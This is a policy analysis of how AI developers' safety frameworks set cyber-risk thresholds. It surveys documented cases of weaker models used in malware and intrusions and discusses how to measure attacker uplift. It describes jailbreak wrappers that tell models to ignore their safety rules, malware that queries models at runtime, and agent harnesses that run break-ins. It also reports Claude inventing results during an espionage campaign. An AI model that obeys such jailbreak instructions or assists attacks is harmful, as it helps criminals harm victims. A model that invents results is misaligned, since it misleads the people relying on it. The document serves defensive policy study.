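| Anthropic (v2.2, since replaced) | Models "notably more capable" than the last one it fully assessed | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | "Destructive", with no figure | It must "significantly enhance" attacks; no fixed baseline |
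| Meta | "Frontier AI" | Three outcomes, including automated break-ins at well-protected companies | "Catastrophic outcome" | Yes, it must "uniquely enable" the attack |

### Which models the developer tests

In principle, a capability threshold applies to models of any size. A model with 20 billion parameters would cross OpenAI's High threshold if it could automate attacks on well-defended networks. But someone has to test the small model to find that out, and developers concentrate their testing on their most capable models.

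OpenAI's examples of what it must test include every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Deciding to publish an existing model's weights or let customers fine-tune it can also bring that model back for review. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases. The clause about distilled models only works if OpenAI runs at least some tests on models it expects to be harmless, because otherwise it would have no way of noticing an unexpected increase.

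Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It assesses later versions if their abilities have risen enough to undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. For models "not on the frontier", the company "may" run a quicker check to decide whether they need the full assessment, so the check is optional. The quicker check is based partly on a model's size, so a framework with no size limit can still give small models less attention.

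Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy compared a new model with the last one given a full assessment. The new model counted as notably more capable if it had at least four times the effective compute (a measure that also allows for better training methods), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated since that assessment. A cheap model released shortly after a flagship would often meet neither condition.

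A model that was safely under the threshold at release can become more useful to attackers without anyone changing it, if better tools come along later. For this reason, OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound. It tries to measure the most that an attacker could get out of a model, so it tests a version that hardly ever refuses, gives it the best available tools, and fine-tunes it if the weights will be public. OpenAI promises to reassess its tests "as needed", which is sensible but sets no deadline for reassessing older models.

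### What the cyber thresholds leave out

The Forum found that most of its members' cyber thresholds are variations on two abilities: helping people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without a human. It lists help with developing "complex malware" among the signs that a model may have reached such a threshold.

The word "complex" excludes a lot of malware. A password stealer built from well-known parts can do a victim serious harm, but few security specialists would call it complex. The Forum also notes that companies describe the necessary uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without an agreed definition, so two companies could test equally helpful models and reach different conclusions.

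Microsoft's framework comes closest to recording smaller amounts of help, with a Medium level for models that partly automate phishing and similar tasks for low-skilled attackers. OpenAI's governance framework also has a lower level, but a model can give a lot of help without rising above it. Tier 1, the lowest of its three cyber tiers, includes models that may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies". A model could therefore help an active criminal gang every day and stay in Tier 1, provided the gang's methods were already known. The wording of Tier 2 is close to that of the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

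In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for "significant" risks that fall short of severe. So far, they cover only weapons of mass destruction and risks from AI research and misaligned models. Ordinary malware would be a natural addition, and the company says it may add other risks later.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed further investigation. The company committed to consulting experts and testing its models, but unlike with biological weapons, it had not tied a required level of safeguards to that ability. A reader who saw only the definition of the ability could easily mistake it for a limit on release.

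### Many small losses

Suppose that criminals use AI-written malware in 20,000 incidents in a year, each costing the victim $50,000. The total loss is:

20,000 × $50,000 = $1 billion

OpenAI's governance framework, like California's SB 53, covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Each of these incidents does one twenty-thousandth of that damage. If the criminals are unconnected, no incident comes close to the threshold, however many there are.

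If a single self-spreading program caused the same losses at 20,000 companies, they would probably count as one incident, even though the victims would have lost the same amount in both cases. Strictly, the program would need one more victim, since the damage has to exceed $1 billion.

The Preparedness Framework has no single-incident rule, but it sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, in the "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If that means at least $200 billion, reaching it would take four million incidents of this size. OpenAI also tracks a risk under the framework only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and a long series of separate thefts does not fit that requirement well. However, the framework's High cyber threshold concerns the scaling of existing attacks, so OpenAI could reasonably treat a large increase in ordinary crime as relevant.

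Meta's framework most clearly allows small losses to add up. One of its three cyber outcomes is "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through fraud and scams at scale. Malware that supported such a campaign might count, but the outcome was plainly written with scams in mind.

The model caused only the part of the $1 billion in losses that wouldn't have happened without it. If the criminals would have managed 18,000 of the incidents anyway, the model added 2,000 incidents and $100 million in losses. The smaller figure should be weighed against the cost of testing and safeguards, and finding it requires evidence about what the attackers could have done without the model.

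### Whether the help must be new

OpenAI tracks a risk only if attackers could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools. It gives 2021, before today's chatbots, as an example cutoff date for those tools. METR's comparison shows that Google DeepMind's biology threshold also measures added harm against a baseline without generative AI.

The developer considers other companies' models later, when it decides which safeguards its own model needs. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations". If they are, it judges that its own release probably adds little risk. It can also accept weaker protection for a model's weights if it decides the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

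OpenAI has a similar provision with more conditions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. So a poorly protected model from one company can lead to weaker safeguards at another, even though neither company's threshold has changed.

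Meta's test is much harder for a weaker model to meet. METR quotes the framework as defining its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model below the frontier seldom enables anything uniquely, because a stronger model can usually do the same. It might do so if the stronger model were available only to vetted customers and the weaker one were free to download. Meta defines its high and moderate levels by how much uplift the model gives, so these could cover a model that falls short of the critical one. (How to measure this marginal risk is a question for experiments.)

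### Mini, Haiku and other smaller versions

Companies usually sell a flagship model alongside smaller, cheaper versions, which often matter more for everyday misuse because they cost less to run. Two OpenAI flagships are useful reference points for how the company classes its smaller models. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, because the company assumes a model has crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out. In September, it judged GPT-6 Astra to be Critical, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

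Under the Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model below High into a smaller version, that version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability. For a smaller version of a High model, OpenAI applies its general test. It assesses whether the smaller version has a plausible chance of reaching the threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards it has already documented are enough.

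OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller, faster version of GPT-5.3-Codex, a week after the original. It ran baseline tests, including some for hacking, and concluded that Spark had no plausible chance of reaching High in either cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI gave Spark the same safety training as its main models but not the same classification. That may well have been right, since a smaller model can be much less capable. But it shows that a company can apply its strictest commercial safeguards to one model and exempt a closely related model days later.

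OpenAI has also classified larger and smaller models the same way. It tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for their joint system card in April 2025 and found that neither reached High in any category. METR notes that OpenAI had rated both o1-preview and o1-mini as medium risk for biology under an earlier version of its framework. The smaller model, o1-mini, helped experts plan enough to receive that rating.

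Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 under the safeguards it calls ASL-3. Two weeks later it released Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same generation, under the less strict ASL-2. It based that decision on how much Haiku might help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yet Anthropic advertised Haiku as programming about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, which had been one of its leading models five months earlier. Programming skill is more relevant to malware than knowledge of pathogens is, though it isn't the same as skill at writing malware. Someone concerned about malware can therefore learn very little from the ASL-2 label.

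Google's framework establishes only that the company may screen a Flash model. Readers need the model's own card to learn whether Google did screen it and whether a full assessment followed. The same is true of OpenAI's Sol models. The card should make clear whether the company tested this exact version or relied on results from a larger one, and whether it tested the model with its refusals switched off. If the card reports only how often the finished model refuses harmful requests, it gives no evidence about the model's underlying ability.

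Companies also classify specialised versions of their models separately. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical. It had rated the older GPT-5.6 Cyber as High. OpenAI gave the new model to a few vetted customers and, on the same day, opened the older one to every customer in its programme for authorised security work. GPT-5.6 Cyber was no longer OpenAI's best hacking model, but it kept its High rating, and customers still needed approval to use it.

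A fixed capability threshold has the advantage that a model's rating does not fall when a better model comes out. Nothing in the Preparedness Framework lowers it, so GPT-5.3-Codex kept its High rating when Astra appeared. The framework can keep duties in place for a below-frontier model, as long as OpenAI made it and it was once strong enough to cross the threshold. It does not apply to another company's model that later catches up with GPT-5.3-Codex.

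### Developers without a framework

A framework binds only the company that adopted it, and that company can change it. The first limit matters most for open-weight models, because many of the most popular ones come from developers that have not published a framework.

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, although twenty had promised one under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an agreement that began at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Several of the twelve release open weights, including Meta with Llama, Google with Gemma, Microsoft with Phi, Nvidia with Nemotron, Cohere with its Command models, and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful uses to see how dangerous it could become.

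Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the French company Mistral were not on the list. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments. Any of the five may have published a framework since then, so a reader should check a developer's site before concluding that the developer has none.

A published framework may not contain a usable threshold. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Nvidia or the South Korean company Naver. Cohere's framework names malware, but without a threshold, nobody outside the company can tell how much help with malware would be too much.

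A developer without a framework isn't necessarily careless, either. Z.ai wasn't on METR's list, but it delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work. In such cases, though, outsiders have no advance promise to compare the company's conduct against.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B falls below every general compute threshold in the laws. As of METR's comparison, Alibaba had no framework that could cover it. If the model had been Google's, Google could have screened it but would not have had to. If it had been OpenAI's, OpenAI would probably have found no plausible chance of the model reaching High and stopped there. In all three cases, the process ends before anyone measures how well the model writes malware.

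### Why developers set a high threshold

OpenAI explains in a footnote to the Preparedness Framework that its threshold is high so that the most severe risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Google DeepMind (2025) gives a similar reason, saying its framework should address risks "in proportion to their severity".

Suppose a flagship model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a $200 billion disaster. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, twenty times the $100 million that the model in the earlier example added through small crimes. A company with only one good team of testers should then put that team on the flagship. But if the chance of disaster is 0.01%, the expected loss falls to $20 million, a fifth of the loss from the small crimes. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to be sure which case applies.

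Safety work on the strongest models also takes extra computing and delays research. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, now mandatory for its most capable training runs, adds about 20% to the computing they need. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that much of the company's research on Astra and on hacking was still on hold until it met a tougher security standard. Requiring the same measures for every small model would be hard to justify.

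Some tests are cheaper than others, though. OpenAI distinguishes automated tests, which it runs on every model the framework covers, from "deep dives" with outside experts and laboratory studies. Scarcity is a good reason to save the experts for the flagship model, but a weaker reason to skip the automated tests on a small one, given that Britain's AI Security Institute could run a long simulated attack for under $100. Someone still has to interpret the results, but that is a modest cost for a company that has just trained a model.

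OpenAI made part of the case against a high threshold in its cybersecurity action plan, where it wrote that groups of attackers don't need the most advanced models to do real harm, and that "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage". If that is right, a company that looks for danger only in models near the High threshold will miss some that attackers find useful.

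The developers' best answer is that they have other protections besides their frameworks. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work covers many harms below the severe level, and Google DeepMind says the same of its other policies. A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests for a simple password stealer and ban a customer who keeps asking, whatever its framework's threshold. This answer is fairly convincing for closed models but fails for open-weight ones, because the tests before release are the developer's last chance to act, and a high threshold may leave it with no duty to run them.

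## Establishing what weaker models have contributed to real malware

Most laws and company frameworks leave out weaker models. How much this matters depends partly on what attackers have already done with such models. The evidence is in incident reports, which vary a lot in quality. Many call an attack "AI-powered" without establishing which model the attacker used or what the model did.

### How to read an incident report

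Five questions help to separate the useful reports from the rest.

- **Did investigators identify the model?** A company that finds misuse in its own logs knows which model it was serving. Investigators may also find a model's name inside the malware or recover the attacker's exchanges with it. The style of the code can suggest that some model helped, but seldom which one.
- **Was the model below the frontier at the time?** The date that matters is when the attacker used the model, which may be months before anyone published a report.
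- **What did the model contribute?** It may have written the malware beforehand, chosen commands during the attack, or only polished a phishing email. Headlines use the same words for all of these.
- **Could the attacker have managed without it?** Reports rarely address this. The attacker's earlier record is a clue, and so is the existence of free tools that do the same job. (Controlled experiments answer the question better.)
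- **What damage followed?** Trying to break into 200 organisations is different from getting into them, and getting in is different from stealing something.

A case is strong evidence for regulating weaker models if investigators identified a weaker model used in the attack, the attacker depended on it, and the attack harmed someone. Few cases come close to meeting all three conditions.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

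In July 2023 the email security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot whose seller advertised it on criminal forums as free of the usual restrictions. The seller said it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had released two years earlier. GPT-J was far below the frontier, since GPT-4 was already on the market. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula, a seventh of the compute at which Europe's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

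SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and found the result disturbingly persuasive. This test is evidence about fraud, and SlashNext did not link the service to any malware attack. The seller closed WormGPT in August 2023 after journalists took an interest in it.

Other sellers then reused the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer services called WormGPT and found that one ran on Grok, xAI's closed model, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The sellers had taken models that customers could have used directly and added instructions telling them to ignore their safety rules.

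Xanthorox shows why advertisements shouldn't be taken at face value. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) described it as a specialised model, built for offensive hacking and for running on private infrastructure. In early 2026 Google's threat analysts reported that it was not a specialised model and instead relied on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini. Anyone who had counted Xanthorox as open-weight misuse would have had to reclassify it as misuse of commercial products.

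Google has found attackers using underground markets that sell AI tools for phishing, malware and vulnerability research. These sales show that criminals want the tools and expect them to help, but they don't show whether the tools work.

### Beginners who made ransomware

In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a 25-year-old man a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years, for creating a computer virus. He had no background in IT. According to the police, he questioned several free chatbots in March 2023 while hiding his purpose, and combined their answers into a program that could encrypt files and demand payment. The police reported no victims.

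This is the clearest criminal conviction of a beginner for making malware with AI, but it provides little evidence about below-frontier models. The public accounts don't establish which model versions he used. GPT-4 came out that same month, and most free chatbots ran on something weaker, so the models were probably a little behind the best. He may well have needed their help, but sample ransomware code had been public since at least 2015, and a determined beginner could have adapted it.

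Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 gives stronger evidence that a malware seller depended on a model. It describes a seller in Britain who offered ransomware kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic, which could read his conversations with Claude, concluded that he couldn't have built or repaired the core parts of the software, such as the encryption, without the model's help. The report names no victim of an attack that used the kits.

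The seller used Claude, and Anthropic's best models were among the strongest available at programming throughout 2025. So the best-documented case of a novice who depended on AI probably involved a frontier model. A weaker model might have worked just as well for him, but no one can tell from Anthropic's logs.

Anthropic later published a much larger sample in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) involved malware development. The analysis doesn't separate Claude's flagship versions from its smaller ones, so it can't show how much of the help came from models below the frontier.

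### Malware that calls a model

Some malware contacts a language model while it is running. The model is then much easier to identify, because the program has to contain its name or address.

One such program, LAMEHUG, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the Alibaba model that fell under every compute threshold and outside every framework. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported that attackers had emailed the malware to government bodies while posing as a ministry official. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to 'Enhance All Stages' of Malicious Attacks* also connects APT28 with Qwen2.5-Coder, in a summary of a November 2025 Google report.

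LAMEHUG contained plain-language descriptions of tasks, such as gathering information about the computer and copying documents. It sent these to the Qwen model, hosted on Hugging Face, and ran the commands that came back. The model is slightly too large to count as small, and it was well below the frontier in July 2025.

The model's contribution looks minor. The commands were short and ordinary, and a competent programmer could have written them into the malware in advance. APT28 had been breaking into government networks for well over a decade without language models. Relying on the model also put the attackers at a disadvantage, because the malware stopped being useful if Hugging Face cut off their access. CERT-UA did not specify in its notice what the attackers had managed to steal. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) called the use of AI-enabled malware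 in active operations a new phase of misuse. The method is new, but that does not mean it is more effective than older ones.

The ransomware PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. It used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model then three weeks old, to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET said that PromptLock looked unfinished and that it hadn't seen anyone use it in an attack, but much of the coverage treated it as a criminal's work. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it and had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, during testing.

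PromptLock therefore belongs with the laboratory evidence. It shows that a model small enough to run on a good laptop could write working attack scripts inside a program that experts had designed around it. It doesn't show that a criminal has done this, or that a beginner could.

A small closed model did somewhat more in PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that ESET discovered. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that PROMPTSPY sent a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models. The model worked out where to tap to achieve the operator's goal, and the malware tapped there. The model was probably useful, because phones arrange their screens differently and a fixed script handles that badly. Still, Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store, and it was able to disable the accounts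 and other assets behind the malware because the attackers depended on a service that Google ran.

### Break-ins run with DeepSeek

The most serious case involving a below-frontier model is the campaign in 14 countries that Ding and Anderson mentioned. CrowdStrike attributes it to Vapor Panda, a group with links to China. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group started using a program called ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies.

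iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes ARTEX as a harness, meaning software that gives a language model tools, keeps a shared record of what it has discovered, and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. Vapor Panda ran it mainly on DeepSeek. Neither outlet gives the version, but this matters less than usual because every DeepSeek model was below the frontier by October 2026. The group also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. This is a bigger gap because ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so a frontier system may have done some of the work.

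A person chose the targets, set the goals and stepped in at decision points. The agents decided which commands to run and tried another route when one failed. The techniques were familiar, and the operator sometimes supplied something crucial to the attack. In an attack on a Greek government body, for example, the operator gave the agents access keys from a file exported in 2022. The organisation had probably never changed those keys.

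The AI made the attackers faster. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) quotes Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, as saying that a human hacker typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A count of commands exaggerates the gain, since an agent may need many attempts at something an expert gets right immediately. But one operator could now pursue many targets at once. CrowdStrike had been following Vapor Panda since 2021 and had not seen it use AI tools before. In this campaign, the group also moved into industries it had not previously targeted. It could surely have broken into some of these organisations without AI, but attacking 200 of them in 11 days would probably have required many more people.

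The number of successful break-ins is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had compromised about 140, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The public accounts do not include an estimate of the financial damage.

Cost helps to explain why a group like this would choose a weaker model. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $420 at an assumed price of $0.30 per million tokens and $7,000 at $5 per million. Discounts for text that a model has already read would lower both figures but leave their ratio much the same, and the difference adds up over hundreds of targets.

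TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, gives a similar explanation in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. It found that hackers preferred DeepSeek to stronger Chinese models because it was cheap to run and had weak safeguards. It had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for them. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing groups linked to the Chinese government using DeepSeek to write exploit code and map a company's networks. It said such groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating routine work to AI. The increase may have other causes, and TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used.

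Storm-0940, like Vapor Panda, used ARTEX. Microsoft found that the group sometimes went from choosing a target to having privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* reported that a separate campaign against South Korean financial organisations ended in stolen data. The published summaries don't identify the models used in those two campaigns, so the campaigns are evidence about the harness more than about weaker models.

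### Cases without a named model

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned to use a zero-day exploit against many organisations at once, and that AI had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second step of logging in. Google based its "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model on the style of the code, which had tutorial-like comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini.

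Google also noted that frontier models are good at noticing this type of flaw, where one part of a program contradicts the purpose of another. That is a reason to suspect the attackers used a strong model, but it isn't enough to identify one, so the case isn't evidence for or against a threshold on weaker models. It is also unclear whether the exploit would have worked well, because SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the attackers' mistakes in implementing it probably interfered with it.

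The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved far more money. The day after the attack, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence that AI was used. But according to Binance's account of 3 November, described in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers posed as company executives in a fake recruitment process, tricked an employee into downloading a malicious coding assignment, and then used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two engineers' computers. Binance said the FBI had linked the theft to North Korea, which denies it.

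The Block's account does not name the model behind the tool or indicate that a model wrote the malware. The tool was apparently useful to the attackers because of its access inside the company. A test of how well a model writes malware would not have detected that problem, so the largest loss in the record has almost no bearing on where to set a threshold for malware-writing ability.

| Case | Model, and how investigators knew | Below the frontier then? | What the model did | Could the attacker have managed without it? | Damage reported |
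|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J, on the seller's word | Yes | Wrote a fraud email in a security company's test | Unknown | No malware attack documented |
| Ransomware maker in Japan, 2023 | Several chatbots, versions unclear | Probably | Supplied parts of the program | Perhaps, by adapting public code | None |
| Ransomware seller in Britain, 2025 | Claude, from Anthropic's logs | Probably not | Wrote and repaired core parts | No, in Anthropic's judgement | Kits on sale; no named victims |
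| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, named in the malware | Yes | Turned task descriptions into commands | Yes | Not stated |
| PromptLock, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, named in the program | Yes | Wrote attack scripts for a prototype | Not applicable | None; academic research |
| PROMPTSPY, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, named in the malware | Yes | Worked out where to tap on a phone's screen | Probably, but less reliably | None stated |
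| Banned Claude accounts, 2025–26 | Claude, from Anthropic's logs; versions not separated | Unclear | Helped develop malware in 560 of 832 accounts | Varied | Not measured |
| Zero-day exploit, 2026 | Unidentified; inferred from code style | Unknown | Helped to find and exploit a flaw | Unknown | None known |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | DeepSeek and an unidentified model, from recovered transcripts | Yes, for DeepSeek | Chose and ran commands | Yes, on a smaller scale | Nine break-ins confirmed; about 140 claimed |
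| Binance, 2026 | None named | Unknown | Attackers misused the company's own AI tool | Unknown | About $6.3 billion taken, $2.85 billion of it frozen or intercepted |

### Why closed models dominate the record

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that most documented misuse so far has involved closed-weight models. If the documented cases reflect what attackers use, lawmakers have less reason to worry about open-weight models that trail the frontier.

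However, some closed models are below the frontier. PROMPTSPY used a closed model that was among the cheapest Google offered. RUSI's observation therefore does not show how much of the documented misuse involved below-frontier models.

The word "documented" matters too. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can search their own logs for misuse and publish what they find. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, as CBS News points out, outsiders have far less insight into what they do with it. The effect on the record is easy to work out:

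actual ratio of closed to open misuse = documented ratio ÷ how many times likelier closed misuse is to come to light

Suppose that 90% of documented cases involve closed models, a ratio of nine to one. If a closed case is three times as likely as an open one to come to light, the actual ratio is three to one. If it is nine times as likely, attackers use the two equally often. Nobody has measured how much more likely closed cases are to come to light, so the correction could be small or very large.

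The cases in the table fit this explanation. Anthropic found the British seller and the 832 banned accounts in its own logs, which cover only Claude. Investigators who examined the malware or recovered transcripts found Qwen, gpt-oss, Flash-Lite and DeepSeek. The ten cases aren't a random sample, and attackers who build a model into malware have other reasons to pick a cheap one. Even so, how investigators find a case clearly affects which models turn up.

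Reporting bias doesn't justify assuming a large amount of hidden misuse, though, because some of the evidence that attackers use closed models comes from sources other than logs of their requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers registering accounts automatically, pooling them and routing requests through relays to get anonymous access to premium models. They would be unlikely to do this if a model they could download for free worked equally well. TeamT5 likewise said that Western models were "highly sought-after" among Chinese hackers, who settled on DeepSeek because the Western safeguards took so much effort to bypass.

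Misuse of open-weight models can sometimes be detected. Many people use these models through a hosting company, which can keep records, as Hugging Face could for LAMEHUG. Victims' computers also hold evidence, whichever model the attacker used. Misuse is hardest to detect when someone runs a model on their own computer to write ordinary malware, then deploys that malware with no trace of the model in it. Small models are well suited to this, so finding few such cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

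### Exaggeration and bad code

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists CrowdStrike's advice to potential victims, which includes installing a detection product "such as the CrowdStrike Falcon sensor". This commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, and CrowdStrike published technical evidence that others can check, but it is a good reason to use the figure of nine break-ins that the company confirmed in writing rather than the 140 it gave to a journalist.

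In 2025, researchers at MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security claimed in a working paper that AI was behind about 80% of ransomware attacks. Independent security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, pointed out that the paper had attributed AI use to well-known ransomware groups without good evidence, and MIT withdrew it.

RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* (27 August 2026) argues that AI has not yet fundamentally changed cybercrime, and criticises security marketers for claiming that it has. It says criminals usually innovate when an existing source of income dries up, and seldom because a new technology has appeared. That would explain why profitable ransomware gangs might be slow to adopt AI. This explanation applies less well to state-backed spies such as Vapor Panda, who aren't working for ransom payments.

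AI developers also have mixed incentives. A report of misuse embarrasses the company whose model the criminal used, but it also advertises the company's vigilance and the power of its product. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 was fairly restrained, describing attackers' gains in the last quarter of 2025, including in malware development, as gains in productivity.

Some of the code was also poor. Besides the flawed zero-day attack, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes two malware families aimed at Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, whose developers used AI to pad them with harmless filler. Comments in CANFAIL described parts of the code as unused, and LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Stronger models make mistakes as well. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code for espionage,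 and that Claude had sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work.

These failures are only somewhat reassuring. Investigators recognise AI-written malware partly by its clumsiness, so the examples they identify will be clumsier than average. If an attacker tidies the code or asks the model to leave out comments, an analyst may never suspect that AI was involved.

### Beginners and skilled attackers

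A threshold for weaker models would be easiest to defend if such models were turning beginners into capable attackers, but there is only partial evidence that they are.

The best statistical evidence comes from the banned Claude accounts. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. After they removed technical skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in how concerning the accounts were. The proportion of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic also saw more users of low and middling skill asking for help inside networks they had already entered.

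These figures have several limitations. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about them, and it acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. An account can score highly without having harmed anyone, because the score adds its components together and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Skilled criminals may be better at avoiding bans, which would make skill look less important than it is. Most of the accounts were preparing tools, and only 54 used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, which was the strongest sign of a high-risk user.

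Specialists disagree about who is behind the ARTEX attacks. iTnews reports that Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called them a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. CrowdStrike attributes the largest campaign to an established espionage group, but thinks the South Korean one was probably the work of an individual in China. Both could be right, since the original code was public until its developer withdrew it in October, and copies still circulate. If an individual with modest skills did steal data from South Korean financial organisations, that would be the closest documented case to a novice doing serious damage. Investigators would still have to establish how skilled the person was and which model they used.

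The evidence is better for skilled attackers. Vapor Panda and the groups that TeamT5 followed already knew how to break into networks, and a below-frontier model let them do it faster and against more targets. But LAMEHUG suggests that a skilled group may adopt a weak model without gaining much.

Among the cases involving beginners, the clearest one of dependence on a model involved Claude, and nobody has fully identified the chatbots used in the Japanese case. Neither case led to a known victim. None of the ten cases involves a beginner who needed an identified below-frontier model and caused confirmed damage. Based on incidents alone, the argument for covering weaker models therefore rests mainly on how they help people who were already dangerous.

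## Measuring how much the model helps an attacker

Incident reports rarely show what an attacker could have done without the model. Experiments can, because researchers can set the same task for similar people with different tools and compare how many succeed. The calculation takes one line:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the best alternative

The hard part is deciding what the best alternative is.

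### How the baseline decides the answer

Suppose a developer publishes a free model with 20 billion parameters, and researchers ask three groups of beginners to build a harmless stand-in for malware. The success rate is 12% in the group with only web search, 40% in the group with an older free model, and 43% in the group with the new model.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model | Uplift |
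|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 12% | 43% | 31 points |
| Older free model | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| Half the beginners would use each | 26% | 43% | 17 points |

Suppose a rule applies to any model with an uplift of at least 10 points. The rule covers the new model if lawmakers chose a web search as the baseline and exempts it if they chose the older model, even though the new model and the experiment are the same in both cases.

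The last row is there because people don't always use the best tool available. Some beginners have never heard of the older model or can't get it running. If half of beginners would use a web search instead, the new model adds 17 points in practice. Choosing a realistic baseline therefore takes some knowledge of what attackers do, and there is little evidence on that.

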